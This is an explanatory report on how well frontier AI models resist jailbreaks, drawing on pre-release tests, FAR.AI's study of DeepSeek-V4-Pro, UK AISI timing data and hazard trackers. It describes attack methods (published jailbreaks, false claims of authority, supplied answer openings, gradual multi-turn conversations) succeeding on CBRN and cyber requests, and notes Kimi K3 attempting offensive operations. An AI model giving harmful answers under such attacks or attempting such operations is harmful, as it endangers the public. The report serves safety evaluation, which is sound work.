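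Tests with the filters turned off are more informative about refusal training. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had access to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the biological filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while every version with the full set of safeguards refused them all. A tester with ordinary access would have seen only refusals and could not have known that the model itself was contributing little to them. Earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused with the filters off, so this weakness was new. During the assessment, which took less than three weeks, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test without the filters. However, passing the test that revealed the problem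 doesn't show how well the new refusals extend to other requests.

An operator's system prompt can also affect how often a model responds harmlessly. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 did so more often with the system prompt used on the company's site, although its training was the same.

These added layers also complicate comparisons between open and closed models. For the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the testers reached closed models through their developers' services but ran open models without safety classifiers. This matches an attacker's real options, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But if closed models score higher, the added layers may be part of the reason, as well as any better refusal training.

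The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), turned off the system-level safeguards of closed American models to test their hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. This is a failure to refuse, but the assessment doesn't compare original requests with altered ones, so it isn't evidence about small changes to a prompt.

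A deployed system can also change after a test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores stayed about the same, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A new filter setting or a model update could cause such a sudden change, so results from July may not describe the services people use in December.

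### A published attack that still worked

In *Security Stress Test*, a study for FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but with three kinds of attack, between 98% and 100% of requests succeeded in every domain.

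| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak for the previous model | 100% | about 15 minutes |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes |
| Supplied start of an answer | 99.6% | about 150 minutes |

The jailbroken model remained almost as capable in biology, chemistry and programming as it was without an attack. Supplying the opening of the model's answer was highly successful, which fits the rival explanation that safety training mostly affects the first words of an answer. However, that attack could also change the prompt and the operator's instructions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the opening.

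The published jailbreak is the most relevant to the coverage explanation. Someone had shared it on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. DeepSeek may have included no examples of it in the new model's safety training. If so, this gap in coverage was not hard to foresee. The coverage explanation is appealing partly because nobody can anticipate every way of asking for something harmful, but here the developer only had to collect an attack that was already public. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, a single example of each known attack was enough to train a guard model that stopped nearly all new prompts of the same types. The DeepSeek result is therefore stronger evidence of how much effort the company put into safeguards than of any limit on what refusal training can achieve.

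Alternatively, DeepSeek may have trained the model on this jailbreak without success, which would count against the claim that adding examples fixes the failures. Struppek and colleagues could not see the training data, so they can't tell from their test whether DeepSeek had trained the model on it.

DeepSeek can't repair copies of its model that people have already downloaded, but it could have added a filter to its own API, where Struppek and colleagues ran their successful attacks. The company isn't known to have acted on the failure. In an earlier test, described in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI got past all the real-time safeguards of a new OpenAI system, and OpenAI addressed the weakness before release.

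### How long experts need

UK AISI has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Among other things, it measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which here means a method that reliably gets accurate answers throughout a harmful project. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the team, compared two models released six months apart. The earlier model took about 10 minutes to break and the later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The team had still broken every model it had tried.

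This is a large improvement, but the evidence comes from two models and one team. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes include little time spent searching for one. Some of the increase may only mean that this attack no longer worked. But the team's methods had improved over two years of testing, which would make the later model look easier to break than it would have with the earlier methods.

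Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak a single model also varied widely, from about 10 minutes for some kinds of harm to about five hours for biological misuse. Across different companies' latest models, it ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes the gains to targeted work by developers, including separate classifiers and extra training, and finds little sign that models become hard to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable. In a public attack contest, scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models.

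A classifier built only for biology is a simpler explanation for the thirtyfold difference between subjects than uneven coverage in refusal training. Uneven coverage would fit the fact that protection was strong only where the developer had concentrated its work. But in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, refusal training on general requests spread easily to specialist subjects when the harm was explicit. If refusal training were responsible for the strong protection in biology, some of that protection should have carried over to other subjects. Grok 4.5 followed a similar pattern in FAR.AI's tests. The ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 had disappeared, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

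### When a tester finds nothing

FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its comparison because they cost too much to run on so many requests. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to fixed prompts and a few scripted follow-up messages, not to adaptive attacks, which are the most likely to work on a well-defended model.

Gradual conversations may be more effective. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office also got past initial refusals from those three chatbots and Grok in covert tests. Neither result necessarily contradicts FAR.AI's, because getting a few useful answers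 is far less than having a method that works on three-quarters of the requests in a domain.

Google DeepMind also objected to the leaderboard on the grounds of severity. WIRED quotes Rohin Shah, who directs the company's work on AGI safety, as saying that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. The objection has some merit, since FAR.AI judged whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate. But accuracy alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between 231 universal jailbreaks and none. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, also put Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in a separate August ranking.

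Newer models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards.

| Model, released November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of getting at least one harmful answer about chemical weapons after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. The real numbers depend on how failures are spread across requests and attacks, and the company might suspend the account first. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in late November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, even the lowest rate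 would give an attacker a 50% chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts.

The result can also depend on how long testers keep trying. If Anthropic had ended the 2025 public trial of its classifiers after five days, the system would have counted as unbroken.
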